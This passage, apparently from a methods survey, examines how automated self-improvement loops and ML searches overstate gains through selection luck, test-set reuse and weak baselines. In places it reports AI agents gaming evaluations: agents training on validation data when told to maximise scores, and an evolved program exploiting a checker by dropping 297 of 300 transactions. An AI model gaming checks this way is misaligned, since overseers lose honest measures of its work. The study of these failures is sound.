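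Another harness study separates two possible causes of overstatement. *HarnessCompass* (2026) tested a harness that a loop had developed with GPT-5.4, unchanged, on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's success rate rose by 8.0 points on the tasks used in development (from 68.0% to 76.0%) and by 3.4 points on the others (from 70.2% to 73.6%). Lucky answers during selection cannot explain the 4.6-point difference between these gains, because Claude's answers played no part in selection. The harness may have suited the development tasks particularly well. But judging by the combined scores, only about a tenth of all the tasks were development tasks, so the gain on them is noisier than the gain on the others.

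The most negative result comes from Wang and colleagues, who split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for developing a harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. The evolved harness changed the held-out score by +1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 0.0 with GPT-5.4 and −1.4 with GPT-5.4 mini. They interpret this as a sign of severe overfitting. But when they developed and tested harnesses on all 89 tasks, the average single-attempt success rate rose only 2.1 points, from 67.6% to 69.7%. A test with 34 tasks cannot reliably distinguish a gain of that size from zero. The simplest reading is that the loop did not improve the harness much in either experiment.

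Luck inflates scores much less when the selection set is large. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude Opus agents develop machine-learning models for eight datasets, each with at least 5,000 validation items. The standard error of an accuracy score on 5,000 items is at most 0.7 points. When the agents learned only whether each model beat the previous best, validation and held-out accuracy differed by between 0.0 and 1.9 points on the five classification datasets. The two also stayed close when the agents saw the full score, even over hundreds of attempts. Large gaps appeared when the researchers gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, and some agents trained their models on that data.

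At the opposite extreme, *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a search with a selection set of six items. A coding agent looked for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on only 32 of them. It tested 34 methods on the results of six models, and the average error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error went from 3.90 points to 4.00, so the search had made no measurable progress.

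The way an agent measures its progress can matter as much as the number of items. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 past machine-learning competitions. Agents that scored their own solutions on data splits they chose placed on average at the 57th percentile of human competitors after 24 hours and the 56th after 72. When a separate program scored every solution on the same hidden data, the agents reached the 72nd percentile after 24 hours and the 76th after 72. Choosing the final solution on fresh data instead of the data used in the search made little further difference.

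Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, including lucky splits and faulty scoring code, caused the decline that earlier studies attributed to overfitting. Their new procedure fixed the splits, hid the answers and took scoring away from the agents at the same time, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

Some gaps between visible and held-out scores are far too large for the winner's curse to explain. In *SpecBench* (2026), Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests of the software it wrote, but its score on held-out tests was 43 to 48 points lower. The visible tests did not reliably show whether the parts of a program worked together. The gap was about the same under three search strategies, so luck in choosing among candidates is unlikely to be the main cause.

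## Does judging hundreds of changes on the same tasks cause overfitting?

A loop that runs for hundreds of rounds usually scores every change on the same selection set. This reuse is adaptive because earlier scores on those tasks shape later proposals. In theory, adaptive reuse can inflate scores far more than picking the best change from a list written in advance. It has usually done little harm on large task sets, and on small ones most of the measured inflation looks like the ordinary luck involved in picking the top scorer.

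### Why feedback makes reuse riskier

Suppose a developer writes down $k$ candidates before seeing any scores, then tests them all on the same $n$ tasks. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a single score strays far from the truth. Adding up the chances for all $k$ candidates gives

$$\Pr(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With 100 candidates and 5,000 tasks, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within 2.9 points of its true value. With 10,000 candidates, the margin grows only to 3.6 points.

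The bound applies only if the candidates do not depend on the tasks. As Blum and Hardt explain in *The Ladder* (2015), it no longer applies once one candidate's score influences the next candidate, because the score contains information about the answers.

The 100 true-or-false questions show how much difference this can make. The best of 100 random answer sheets gets about 62.5% right. Suppose instead that the proposer sees the total score of each of 99 random sheets. It reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50, so a typical sheet is then right on about 54% of these questions. It then builds a final sheet from the majority answer to each question, and this sheet gets about 79% right. With 399 random sheets, the final sheet gets 94% right, while the best single sheet would get about 65%. On new questions, the same proposer would still be guessing and would get about 50% right.

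A proposer that merges rules from several high-scoring prompts could do a weaker version of this by accident, though no developer would build a loop to do it deliberately. Human analysts make a similar mistake, known as Freedman's paradox, when they pick the variables that look significant in a dataset, fit a regression to the same data, and find strong relationships where none exist.

### Limiting what each test reveals

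One remedy is to reveal less about the test data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout. An analyst develops ideas on one set of data, and a program called Thresholdout checks them against a second, hidden set. If an idea does about equally well on both, the analyst learns only that it passed. Otherwise, the program returns the idea's average score on the hidden set, with random noise added.

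The number of checks can then grow exponentially with the size $n$ of the hidden set, as long as the number of failed checks grows no faster than $n^2$. The proof uses differential privacy, a theory developed to protect personal records. The noise limits how much any single item affects the answers, so the analyst cannot tailor an idea to particular items.

A second method, SparseValidate, answers only yes-or-no questions about the hidden set. If all its answers fit into $b$ bits, they can lead the analyst to at most $2^b$ different next steps. The analyst could in principle have listed all these steps in advance, so a version of the fixed-list bound applies again.

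Blum and Hardt use the same counting argument for competition leaderboards. Their method, the Ladder, compares each new entry with the team's previous best. If the entry is better by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. With a margin of one point, a team can see at most about 100 improvements, however many entries it submits.

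The guarantee covers only the best score so far. This restriction matters because, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can accurately score many more than $n^2$ adaptively chosen entries. For $k$ entries, the Ladder's error is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, while an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with $\sqrt{k}$, as in the majority-vote example.

These worst-case guarantees are weak at the sizes most loops use. With 100 entries and 10,000 tasks, the Ladder's theorem guarantees an error of at most about 15 points, even with the best choice of margin. With 100 tasks, it guarantees nothing useful. The method can do much better in practice. When Blum and Hardt attacked both kinds of leaderboard with entries designed to exploit the scores, the ordinary one quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. On real entries from a photo-quality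 competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, the two leaderboards did not differ significantly because the contestants had hardly overfitted.

### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

Image-recognition researchers had been reusing the same test sets for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, tested whether this had inflated accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and accuracy fell by 4% to 10% across a wide range of models.

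Newer models lost less accuracy than older ones, the opposite of what overfitting through reuse should produce, since newer models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by the same four researchers, reports a similar pattern on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Scores were lower on new images, but the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. Small differences between the old and new pictures probably explain most of the drop.

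During a Kaggle contest, teams repeatedly test their entries against a public ranking, but a separate set of data, used only once, decides the winners. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the public and final rankings of over one hundred of these contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Later theory suggests some reasons why reusing the same tasks may cause less overfitting than expected. Competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand entries may amount to far fewer distinct ones. Tasks with many possible answers are also harder to exploit, because a low score rules out an answer without revealing the right one.

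This history is reassuring only for loops with similar amounts of data. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and the ImageNet set that researchers reused has 50,000, while a loop that improves a coding agent may have 25 tasks.

### Can a successful strategy fit into 32 tokens?

Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful machine-learning strategies are short. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but what survives is often a brief recipe: a type of network, an optimiser, a batch size. If the recipe is one of $M$ possible descriptions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

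$$|\text{validation score} - \text{true score}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is the fixed-list bound solved for the error, with the $M$ descriptions as the list. The number of scores the researcher looked at does not appear in the formula.

To test the idea, one agent, the explorer, developed models using validation scores. A second agent read the explorer's records and compressed the winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third agent, the reproducer, received this prompt and the training data, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code. If the explorer's success had depended on quirks of the validation set, the reproducer should have failed to match that success.

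Across eight datasets, the researchers compressed 41 strategies, each from a point where the explorer had reached a new best score. The reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's result on 38 of them, with either prompt length. With an empty prompt, it did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts contained useful information. One strategy for training a language model still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but failed at eight tokens, which left out the batch size and two other details.

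The experiment is better evidence than the bound, which allows an error of about 20 points for a 32-token prompt, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items. The experiment rules out severe overfitting, but it could miss a loss of two or three points, since 5% of a 94% accuracy is 4.7 points.

Restricting what went into the search did no harm either. When the explorer learned only whether each model beat the previous best, on held-out data from all eight datasets its final models did as well as those developed with full scores, or slightly better. With up to 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the seventh improvement can have about 14 million different histories. That gives an error bound of 4.7 points with 5,000 items and 33 points with 100 items. When accuracy is high, a sharper calculation roughly halves the 4.7-point bound.

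The researchers also compressed strategies from the runs in which agents had the validation data and were told to maximise the score. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the explorer's validation result was more than 10% better than its held-out result. In all 38 cases, the reproducer failed to match the explorer, even with 128 tokens. It failed at only six of the other 64 checkpoints. The contrast with the ordinary runs reflects more than access and instructions, because several tasks also had added label errors or much smaller validation sets, in one case 200 images instead of 5,000.

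### Memorisation or selection noise?

Scores can drop from validation to test because a solution adapted to the particular validation items (memorisation), or because an ordinary solution was selected for a lucky validation score (selection noise). Hiding the validation data helps against memorisation, and better measurement helps against selection noise.

In 2025 Toledo and colleagues studied research agents on MLE-bench, a benchmark built from Kaggle competitions. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that, in this study, choosing each agent's final entry by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of runs that earned a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. This somewhat overstates the avoidable loss, because choosing by test score also favours entries that were lucky on the test. Performance also declined when the agents searched for longer, which Toledo and colleagues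 attributed to overfitting.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues designed AIRA2, with its hidden scoring, partly to check that explanation. They used 10% of the labelled data to score solutions during the search and another 10% to choose the final entry. The solution with the best search score did not get steadily worse on the test as the search went on, and choosing the final entry with the untouched 10% did not give much better results. If the agents had been memorising the search data, both effects should have appeared.

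When agents split the data and score themselves, an easy split raises one solution's score but not its rivals'. If all solutions share the split, an easy one raises every score, so much of the luck cancels out, as in a paired comparison. Faulty code also distorted the scores. In one case, a bug produced a perfect validation score regardless of the data, and no later solution could beat it.

The evidence therefore points to noisy and faulty scoring, rather than memorisation, as the explanation. Even with hidden scoring, the agents finished about four percentile points lower than they would have if they had always chosen their best solution. Hambardzumyan and colleagues caution that memorisation could become a problem with more computing power.

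*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the usual gap between validation and test improvement. It ran six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, three times each, with 100 steps per run, and divided every improvement by the full range of the task's metric. On that scale, the average test improvement was between 0.13 and 0.19, depending on the agent, and the average gap was between 0.025 and 0.045, or 13% to 30% of the test improvement. Autoresearch, the simple greedy method, was in the middle, with a gap of 0.033.

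Zou and colleagues ignored the sign of these gaps, so a run that did better on the test than in validation adds to the average just like one that did worse. Noise alone would make the average positive, so it does not measure how much validation scores overstate test performance.

A gap can also be a poor guide to which system is better. In the second round of their Quran-verse experiment, Askarbekuly and colleagues gave Claude Code and Codex 151 recordings and withheld another 107. The table shows each agent's average error score over three runs (lower is better).

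| Agent | Development recordings | Sealed recordings | Sealed, without rejection errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.069 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| Codex | 0.020 | 0.251 | 0.085 |

Nearly all of the apparent difference in overfitting between Codex and Claude came from one recording. Codex's average gap was 4.5 times as large as Claude's, but the sealed set contained only two recordings that were not recitations, and one Codex program failed to reject one of them, which added 0.5 to its score. Without that error, the average gaps were 0.065 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude, and Codex's programs did better than Claude's on the sealed recordings.

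The long Codex runs show little sign of harm from reuse, but little benefit either. One run stopped after eight experiments with a development error of 0.045. The other two continued for 20 and 22 experiments and reached development errors below 0.01. On the sealed recordings, all three had errors between 0.079 and 0.088, again excluding the rejection error. The extra experiments appear to have tuned the programs to the development recordings without making them worse on the sealed ones, though three runs are not enough to be sure.

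### When a lucky incumbent blocks better candidates

Reusing the same tasks can also make a loop too conservative. If the incumbent scored well partly by luck, later candidates have to beat an inflated score, an effect Hu and Tang call lock-in. The size of the effect depends on how much of the incumbent's luck the candidates inherit.

Suppose the incumbent's score is 8 points too high by luck, and a new candidate is truly 3 points better. If none of that luck carries over to the candidate, its measured gain will average −5 points, and the loop will probably reject it. If half carries over, because the candidate gives many of the same answers, the average is −1. If three quarters carries over, the average is +1. A small edit can therefore replace a lucky incumbent more easily than an equally good new approach can.

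Hu and Tang's loops show the pattern that lock-in would produce. In the 16-task loops, changes that replaced an earlier winner were overstated by about half as much as predicted for fresh tasks. The overstatement was also about half the predicted amount with 64 tasks (1.9 points instead of 3.7) and with 256 (0.5 instead of 1.1).

The overstatement was also smaller than predicted in loops that rejected every candidate in the first generation and so kept their starting instruction. With 16 tasks, the first change these loops accepted was overstated by 6.3 points on average, compared with a prediction of 9.6. The starting instruction had not been selected for its score, but luck could still have raised the score that candidates had to beat, because an instruction that is kept after several comparisons is more likely to have been tested on tasks that happened to suit it.

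These results don't isolate lock-in as the cause, because Hu and Tang made the comparison after the runs had finished, against predictions that were only roughly right. They also could not tell whether lock-in made the loops reject any real improvements. Among late candidates, 14% had held-out gains between 0 and 1.8 points, and almost none beat the incumbent, but gains that small can't be distinguished from zero.

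### How much can the feedback give away?

The risk of memorisation depends on how much the proposer can learn about the answers and how much of that an edit can store. Information theory gives an upper limit on how much the proposer could learn. The table shows this limit, in bits, for a single test of one candidate. It compares a set of 16 questions with 50 possible answers each, as in Hu and Tang's smallest TREC runs, with a set of 5,000 images in ten categories.

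| What the proposer sees | 16 questions | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the candidate beat the best so far | 1 | 1 |
| The total score | 4 | 12 |
| Pass or fail on each item | 16 | 5,000 |
| The correct answer to each item | 90 | 16,600 |

Specifying all the correct answers takes 90 bits for the small set of 16 answers and about 16,600 bits for the large set of 5,000 images. In principle, 23 total scores could be enough to work out the small set's answers, while the large set would take at least 1,350. Real scores provide much less information than the maximum because they are partly predictable. But pass-or-fail results for each task, or error reports that include the expected answer, can reveal a small set's answers very quickly.

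In Hu and Tang's main study, the proposer learned only one thing from the selection tasks, which was the current instruction. Each generation could therefore reveal at most which of four candidates had won, or that none had. That is 2.3 bits per generation, or 46 over the whole run. Yet with 16 tasks, the final scores were 13 to 20 points too high. Most of that inflation must have come from choosing candidates that scored well by luck, and hiding the tasks more carefully would not have removed it.

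The length of an edit matters because it limits how many answers the edit can contain. A 16-token training recipe is too short to hold 5,000 image labels. The Codex programs from the first round of the Quran experiment ran to about 400 lines or more, which is easily enough to hold 41 verse numbers. A long prompt with worked examples, or a memory file that grows after every task, has similar room.

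Reusing the same tasks is therefore least risky when a loop has thousands of selection tasks, reports only a total score or a yes or no, and keeps its changes short. The risk is highest when the proposer sees individual results from a few dozen tasks and can write long prompts or programs. Loops that improve coding agents can easily meet these high-risk conditions, because their tasks are expensive to run and the records of failed attempts are often the proposer's best source of ideas.

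## What did earlier automated machine-learning search teach about such claims?

Researchers were automating the search for better machine-learning systems well before language-model agents existed. In the late 2010s, much of this work went into neural architecture search, in which a program picks the layers of a neural network and the connections between them. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides such a program into three parts: the search space (the designs it can express), the search strategy (how it picks the next design) and the performance estimate (how it scores a design). A self-improvement loop has the same parts, and a better final score can come from any of them or from the way the developers train the selected design.

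### Random search with a fair budget

Random search draws designs at random, scores them and keeps the best. Because it learns nothing from earlier scores, it can serve as a baseline for measuring how much a cleverer strategy adds. Early papers included this baseline but tested very few random designs. The paper on ENAS, a leading method, tested one. The paper on its rival DARTS tested eight on one benchmark and 24 on another. If the quality of designs follows a normal curve, the best of eight lies about 1.4 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 300 about 2.9.

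Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS and the same search space. Their version trained each design briefly, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this. It got through more than 300 designs on Penn Treebank, a language-modelling benchmark, and more than 700 on CIFAR-10. Lower is better in both columns:

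| Method | Penn Treebank (perplexity) | CIFAR-10 (error, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier random search, 8 or 24 designs | 59.4 | 3.29 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85 |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89 (best result) |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76 |

When random search was given a fair budget, DARTS's lead over it shrank from 3.7 to 0.7 points on Penn Treebank and from 0.53 to 0.27 points on CIFAR-10. DARTS still won, but most of its original lead on Penn Treebank, and about half on CIFAR-10, came from the weak baseline.

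The shared-weights version of random search trains one large network that contains every design, then scores thousands of random designs without training each separately. Its perplexity of 55.5 was a record for architecture search on Penn Treebank. When Li and Talwalkar reran the whole search with new seeds, they got 56.5, which is worse than DARTS. Six runs on CIFAR-10 had error rates from 2.85% to 3.00%, and the table lists the best one. They report that they also used the CIFAR-10 test images to choose among the random designs, so the 2.85% isn't a true held-out result.

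They had also tuned this baseline, which lowered its average CIFAR-10 error over four trials from 3.45% to 3.03%. That change was larger than the gap between early-stopped random search and DARTS. Few readers could have checked for such effects in other work. Of 12 architecture-search papers at major conferences in 2018 and 2019, none came with all the code, random seeds and tuning records needed to reproduce its results exactly.

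### When the average design is already good

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared search methods with an even easier baseline to beat, the average random design with no search. They tested eight methods on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they trained eight random designs from the method's search space and eight designs the method had found, using the same training recipe for both.

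Across the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched designs were on average only 0.14% more accurate than random designs, in relative terms, and in 13 combinations the random designs did better. Only PDARTS beat random designs on all five datasets. The average relative gain was 0.27% on CIFAR-10, where the methods' developers had tuned their settings, and 0.10% on the other four datasets.

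The training recipe mattered much more than the search method. On CIFAR-10, switching from the simplest recipe to one with longer training, wider networks and several ways of varying the images raised the accuracy of random designs by over three percentage points, while the best gain from any search method was 0.69 points. With the full recipe, the best of eight random designs reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the record at the time.

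The search space explains why the search strategy mattered so little. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space, and all scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. Even a deliberately poor set of operations lowered the average by only 0.18 points, so the high scores came mostly from the hand-designed layout around those operations.

With a range that narrow, the random seed can determine the ranking. When the researchers trained 32 designs with two seeds, about a quarter of all pairs of designs changed order. This suggests that roughly a quarter to a third of the variation between designs was luck. The best of the 214 designs led the average by 0.53 points, and by the shrinkage formula, about 0.4 points of that lead would remain after retraining.

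A 2019 study by Sciuto, Yu and others examined the search phase of DARTS, ENAS and NAO. According to Yang and colleagues, experts had engineered all three search spaces so well that any random design performed very well. Sciuto and colleagues recommended early-stopped random search, averaged over several seeds, as the baseline.

A capable proposer can have the same effect in a language-model loop. When the first generation of rewrites produces nearly all the gain, as in Hu and Tang's runs with Qwen3.5-4B, the improvement is due mainly to the model's ability to write a decent instruction, and hardly at all to the later rounds of selection.

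### Tuning that discards a better configuration

Developers also automate the choice of hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that they fix before training. They usually score each configuration by cross-validation, which means splitting the data into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been the test set once. If a developer tries 100 configurations and reports the best score, that score will tend to be too high because of the winner's curse, even though no model was tested on data it was trained on.

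Cawley and Talbot (2010) pointed out that a selection score can mislead through its variance as well as its bias. According to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025), Cawley and Talbot's experiments on synthetic data showed validation scores improving while test performance got worse, but they found only limited evidence of this on real data.

Nested cross-validation removes the selection bias from the final score. The developer sets aside one of five parts of the data, runs the entire search on the other four (with its own inner cross-validation), and scores the winner once on the part set aside. Repeating this for every part gives five scores to average. The five searches may pick different configurations, so the average describes the tuning procedure rather than any one configuration. With 100 configurations, the searches take 2,500 training runs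 instead of 500. A self-improvement loop would have to restart for each part with no memory of earlier attempts. These restarts would also show how much its results vary between reruns.

An honest final score doesn't guarantee a good choice, however. Schneider and colleagues use the word "overtuning" for cases in which a search replaces a configuration with one that validates better but tests worse. They measured it by comparing the final choice with the best earlier incumbent, in published records from seven large collections of tuning runs:

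| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| No earlier incumbent was better on the test | about 60% |
| Final choice lost some of the best test gain | about 40% |
| Final choice was worse than the first configuration tried | about 10% |

The 40% includes the 10%. Most losses were small, and 70% of all runs lost less than a tenth of their best improvement.

These shares leave out the 38.5% of runs that never improved the test score by more than 0.1 points (on a 100-point scale), some of which may also have ended below their starting point. But the best earlier incumbent is picked as the highest of several noisy test scores, which exaggerates how much the search lost. The rates also varied widely, from almost no overtuning in one collection to more than half of the runs in each of two others.

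Across 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, having 5,000 data points instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by nearly half, and scoring with repeated cross-validation instead of a single split cut them by 38%. Longer searches raised the odds, but the effect levelled off after about 375 configurations.

One of their results shows why inflation alone isn't enough to judge a search. When the search used a single validation split and a ranking score called ROC AUC, drawing a new split for every configuration widened the gap between validation and test scores by 5.5 points. Yet the chosen configurations did about 0.6 points better on the test. Each validation score had more independent noise, but no configuration could win the whole search by happening to suit one split. In most other settings, new splits didn't help.

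### The untuned rival

A new method can also look better than an old one because its developers tuned only the new one. This is well documented for optimizers, the rules that adjust a network's weights during training. Many papers have claimed that their optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care. For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time, kept a new value only if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no change helped. They ran this full search on small models and used the results to choose settings for larger ones. They measured each speed-up by estimating how much more data AdamW would have needed to reach the same loss.

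No alternative exceeded 1.4 times AdamW's speed. The best were about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models, with 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. Tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. A paper that used this recipe as its baseline could therefore have reported a twofold speed-up from an optimizer no better than AdamW. Soap's claimed speed-up of 1.4, measured against a separately tuned baseline, was among the claims closest to the re-measured value.

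Even the remaining 1.1 may be worth little, because it measures data rather than time, and the fastest optimizers can need up to 10% more computation per step. On ten benchmarks, the 1.2-billion-parameter model averaged 67.15% with AdamW and 66.98% with Muon, one of the best alternatives. The ranking of the alternatives is also unsettled. Wen and colleagues found Muon faster than a method called Mars, but a concurrent study by Semenov and others ranked Muon below Mars. The smaller batches in the Semenov study probably explain most of the disagreement. Still, the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, adopted a version of Muon.

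The loss curves of different optimizers crossed during training, so an early comparison could pick the wrong one. Li and Talwalkar saw the same problem with network designs. Of four designs that DARTS had found, the one that ranked first after 100 passes through the data ranked last after 600. A loop like autoresearch judges each edit after five minutes of training, so it runs this risk hundreds of times.

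### A significance test for speed records

The modded-nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

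Training results vary from run to run, so a contestant could shorten training slightly and wait for a lucky run to reach the target. The rules in *modded nanogpt*, a copy of the project's repository from early 2025, block this by requiring enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that the average loss is no higher than 3.28. For $n$ runs with mean loss $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the natural test statistic is

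$$t = \frac{3.28-\bar{x}}{s/\sqrt{n}}.$$

Suppose the mean is 3.2785 and the standard deviation is 0.0015. Four runs give $t = 2$ and a p-value of about 0.07, so the record fails. Sixteen runs with the same mean and standard deviation give $t = 4$ and a p-value of about 0.0006, so it passes.

One advantage of this rule over a greedy loop is that a lucky loss in an old record doesn't make the next record harder to set, because every contestant must reach the same fixed target with fresh runs. Another is that a harmful change accepted by mistake hinders the next attempt, since contestants usually build on the previous record's code.

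The test, however, applies to the whole training script rather than to its newest change. It also doesn't account for failed attempts. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported a record of 81.2 seconds, a 0.6-second improvement after dozens of failed experiments. A script whose true average loss is exactly 3.28 has a 1% chance of passing. Among 50 such scripts, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, although that script would miss the target only slightly, if at all.

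The same gap makes it hard to judge what AI agents have contributed. Four of the 77 records credit an agent together with a human, and METR notes that nobody knows how many failed attempts came before them or how much computing they used. One agent did discover that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings for months. Anyone can confirm that without statistics by reading the code.

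### What survived from autoresearch

Karpathy's autoresearch agent found its 20 or so changes on a 12-layer model. The re-test used a 24-layer model and nanochat, Karpathy's own training code. The target was the score of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on CORE, a combination of 22 tests. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records the results before and after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Identical runs | 7 | 5 |
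| Average CORE score (target 0.2565) | 0.2571 | 0.2690 |
| Validation error (bits per byte) | 0.71854 | 0.71808 |
| Training tokens per parameter | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| Training time (hours) | 2.02 | 1.80 |

The older version's seven scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, and three fell short of the target. Their average was above the target by less than a third of its standard error, so this record would have failed the speedrun's test. Comparing one run from before the agent's changes with one from after would have given little evidence of their effect.

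Five new runs provide much stronger evidence. If they varied as much as the old ones, the 0.012-point rise in the average CORE score is nearly four standard errors. The new version also used 8% less data. Karpathy did not shorten training further because the validation error, a less noisy measure, was only just better than before. The 11% reduction in time therefore comes from comparing versions of nearly equal quality.

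The evidence for individual changes is weaker. Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* lists several, including fixes for a missing multiplier in the attention mechanism, missing regularisation and poorly chosen AdamW settings, and says that all the improvements transferred to the larger model. But the five runs in the log tested them only together. If a greedy rule kept all 20 changes, they are unlikely to all be luck, because such a rule would keep only about six of 700 useless proposals on average.

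However, settings tuned on one model size do not always transfer to another. According to the same log, a batch size tuned on the 12-layer model was too small for a 26-layer one, and doubling it helped set an earlier record.

Others have since rerun loops of this kind from the start. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports three independent runs of a team of agents on the nanochat task, with final validation errors of 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780, a standard deviation of 0.0010. If that estimate is right, detecting a true difference of 0.001 between two methods would take about 16 runs of each, so a single run cannot support a claim of a difference that small.

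The AI company Prime Intellect, which has AI models compete on the speedrun, also found improvements hard to distinguish from seed noise. It launched at least three runs for most models and continued the best one if it looked promising. This saves compute, but even when three runs differ only by chance, the best is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so it is fairer to compare models by the average of all three.

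### Dividing the credit

*Rehearse* (2026) shows how an experiment can separate the effects of a loop's parts. It compares versions of Karpathy's loop that use the same model to generate ideas, with 100 experiments per run and five seeds each. The plain loop, which proposes one idea and tries it, reduced validation error by 7.1% on average. Proposing several ideas and trying the first reduced it by 6.9%, while trying the one the model predicted would work best reduced it by 8.4%. The extra ideas therefore helped only when there was a way to choose among them. The results also depend on when they are measured. After 30 experiments, the full method, which adds a store to the prediction step, had reduced error by 8.9% and the plain loop by only 3.3%, but the plain loop reached 7.1% by the end.

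The older re-evaluations suggest a fuller breakdown. Let "tuned start" be the original system after ordinary tuning, and "random" the result of random search in the loop's own search space, with the loop's budget. Then

$$\text{final} - \text{start} = (\text{tuned start} - \text{start}) + (\text{random} - \text{tuned start}) + (\text{final} - \text{random}).$$

The first bracket is the gain from tuning, the second is the gain from sampling the search space at random, and only the third comes from the search strategy. Every term should be a held-out score averaged over several reruns. For a language-model loop, "random" can mean sampling many proposals from the same model without showing it any scores.

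In prompt optimisation, the first bracket can be most of the total, as it was when Zeng and colleagues added a single sentence to the original prompts. The baseline also needs its own tuning. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW, so giving both the same value would have put one of them at a disadvantage. A developer who compares a loop's product with the original system should likewise give each the same number of tuning trials, rather than copy the settings that the loop found for its winner.

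## Does evolving programs beat sampling many and keeping the best?

In program evolution, a language model rewrites code, an evaluator runs each new version, and the scores influence what the model rewrites next. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search this way for mathematical constructions and algorithms, and ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems) searches for agent scaffolds. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes an open-source system of this kind, which keeps an archive of programs with their scores. Each round, it picks a parent program, favouring those with high scores and few offspring, and shows it to the model with a few others from the archive. The model writes a changed version, which joins the archive once the evaluator has scored it.

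Best-of-N sampling is a simpler alternative to evolving programs. It samples many solutions from the same model, without showing it any earlier attempts, and keeps the best. It is the counterpart of random search in architecture search, and it is a budget-matched baseline if it gets the same number of model calls, evaluations or dollars as the evolutionary search. If evolution can't beat it, the gain comes from the model's ability and the number of attempts, not from learning from earlier programs.

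### Exact and noisy evaluators

One standard problem is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A short program can check any proposed arrangement and gives the same result every time, so the noise $\sigma$ is zero. The false gain $\sigma\,m_{N+1}$ is therefore also zero, however many arrangements the search has tried. Lange and colleagues used a checker that tolerated errors of up to a millionth, but rounding is easy to deal with because shrinking every radius by $10^{-8}$ made their arrangement strictly valid. This lowered the total from 2.6359831 to 2.6359828, still above AlphaEvolve's 2.63586.

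A search may find a record arrangement by luck in one run and miss it in the next, so a single success is weak evidence that the method is better than its rivals. When an agent scaffold is scored on a few dozen questions, the score itself is also doubtful because of the winner's curse.

Exact checks help only if they cover the whole task. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on several problems. In one problem, a program had to schedule 300 transactions so that they finished quickly. The best program scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result, by scheduling three transactions and dropping the other 297. The official checker didn't test whether every transaction had been scheduled. Only two of the 40 runs of the method that produced this program found the loophole, so a study with three runs of that method would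 have missed it about 85% of the time.

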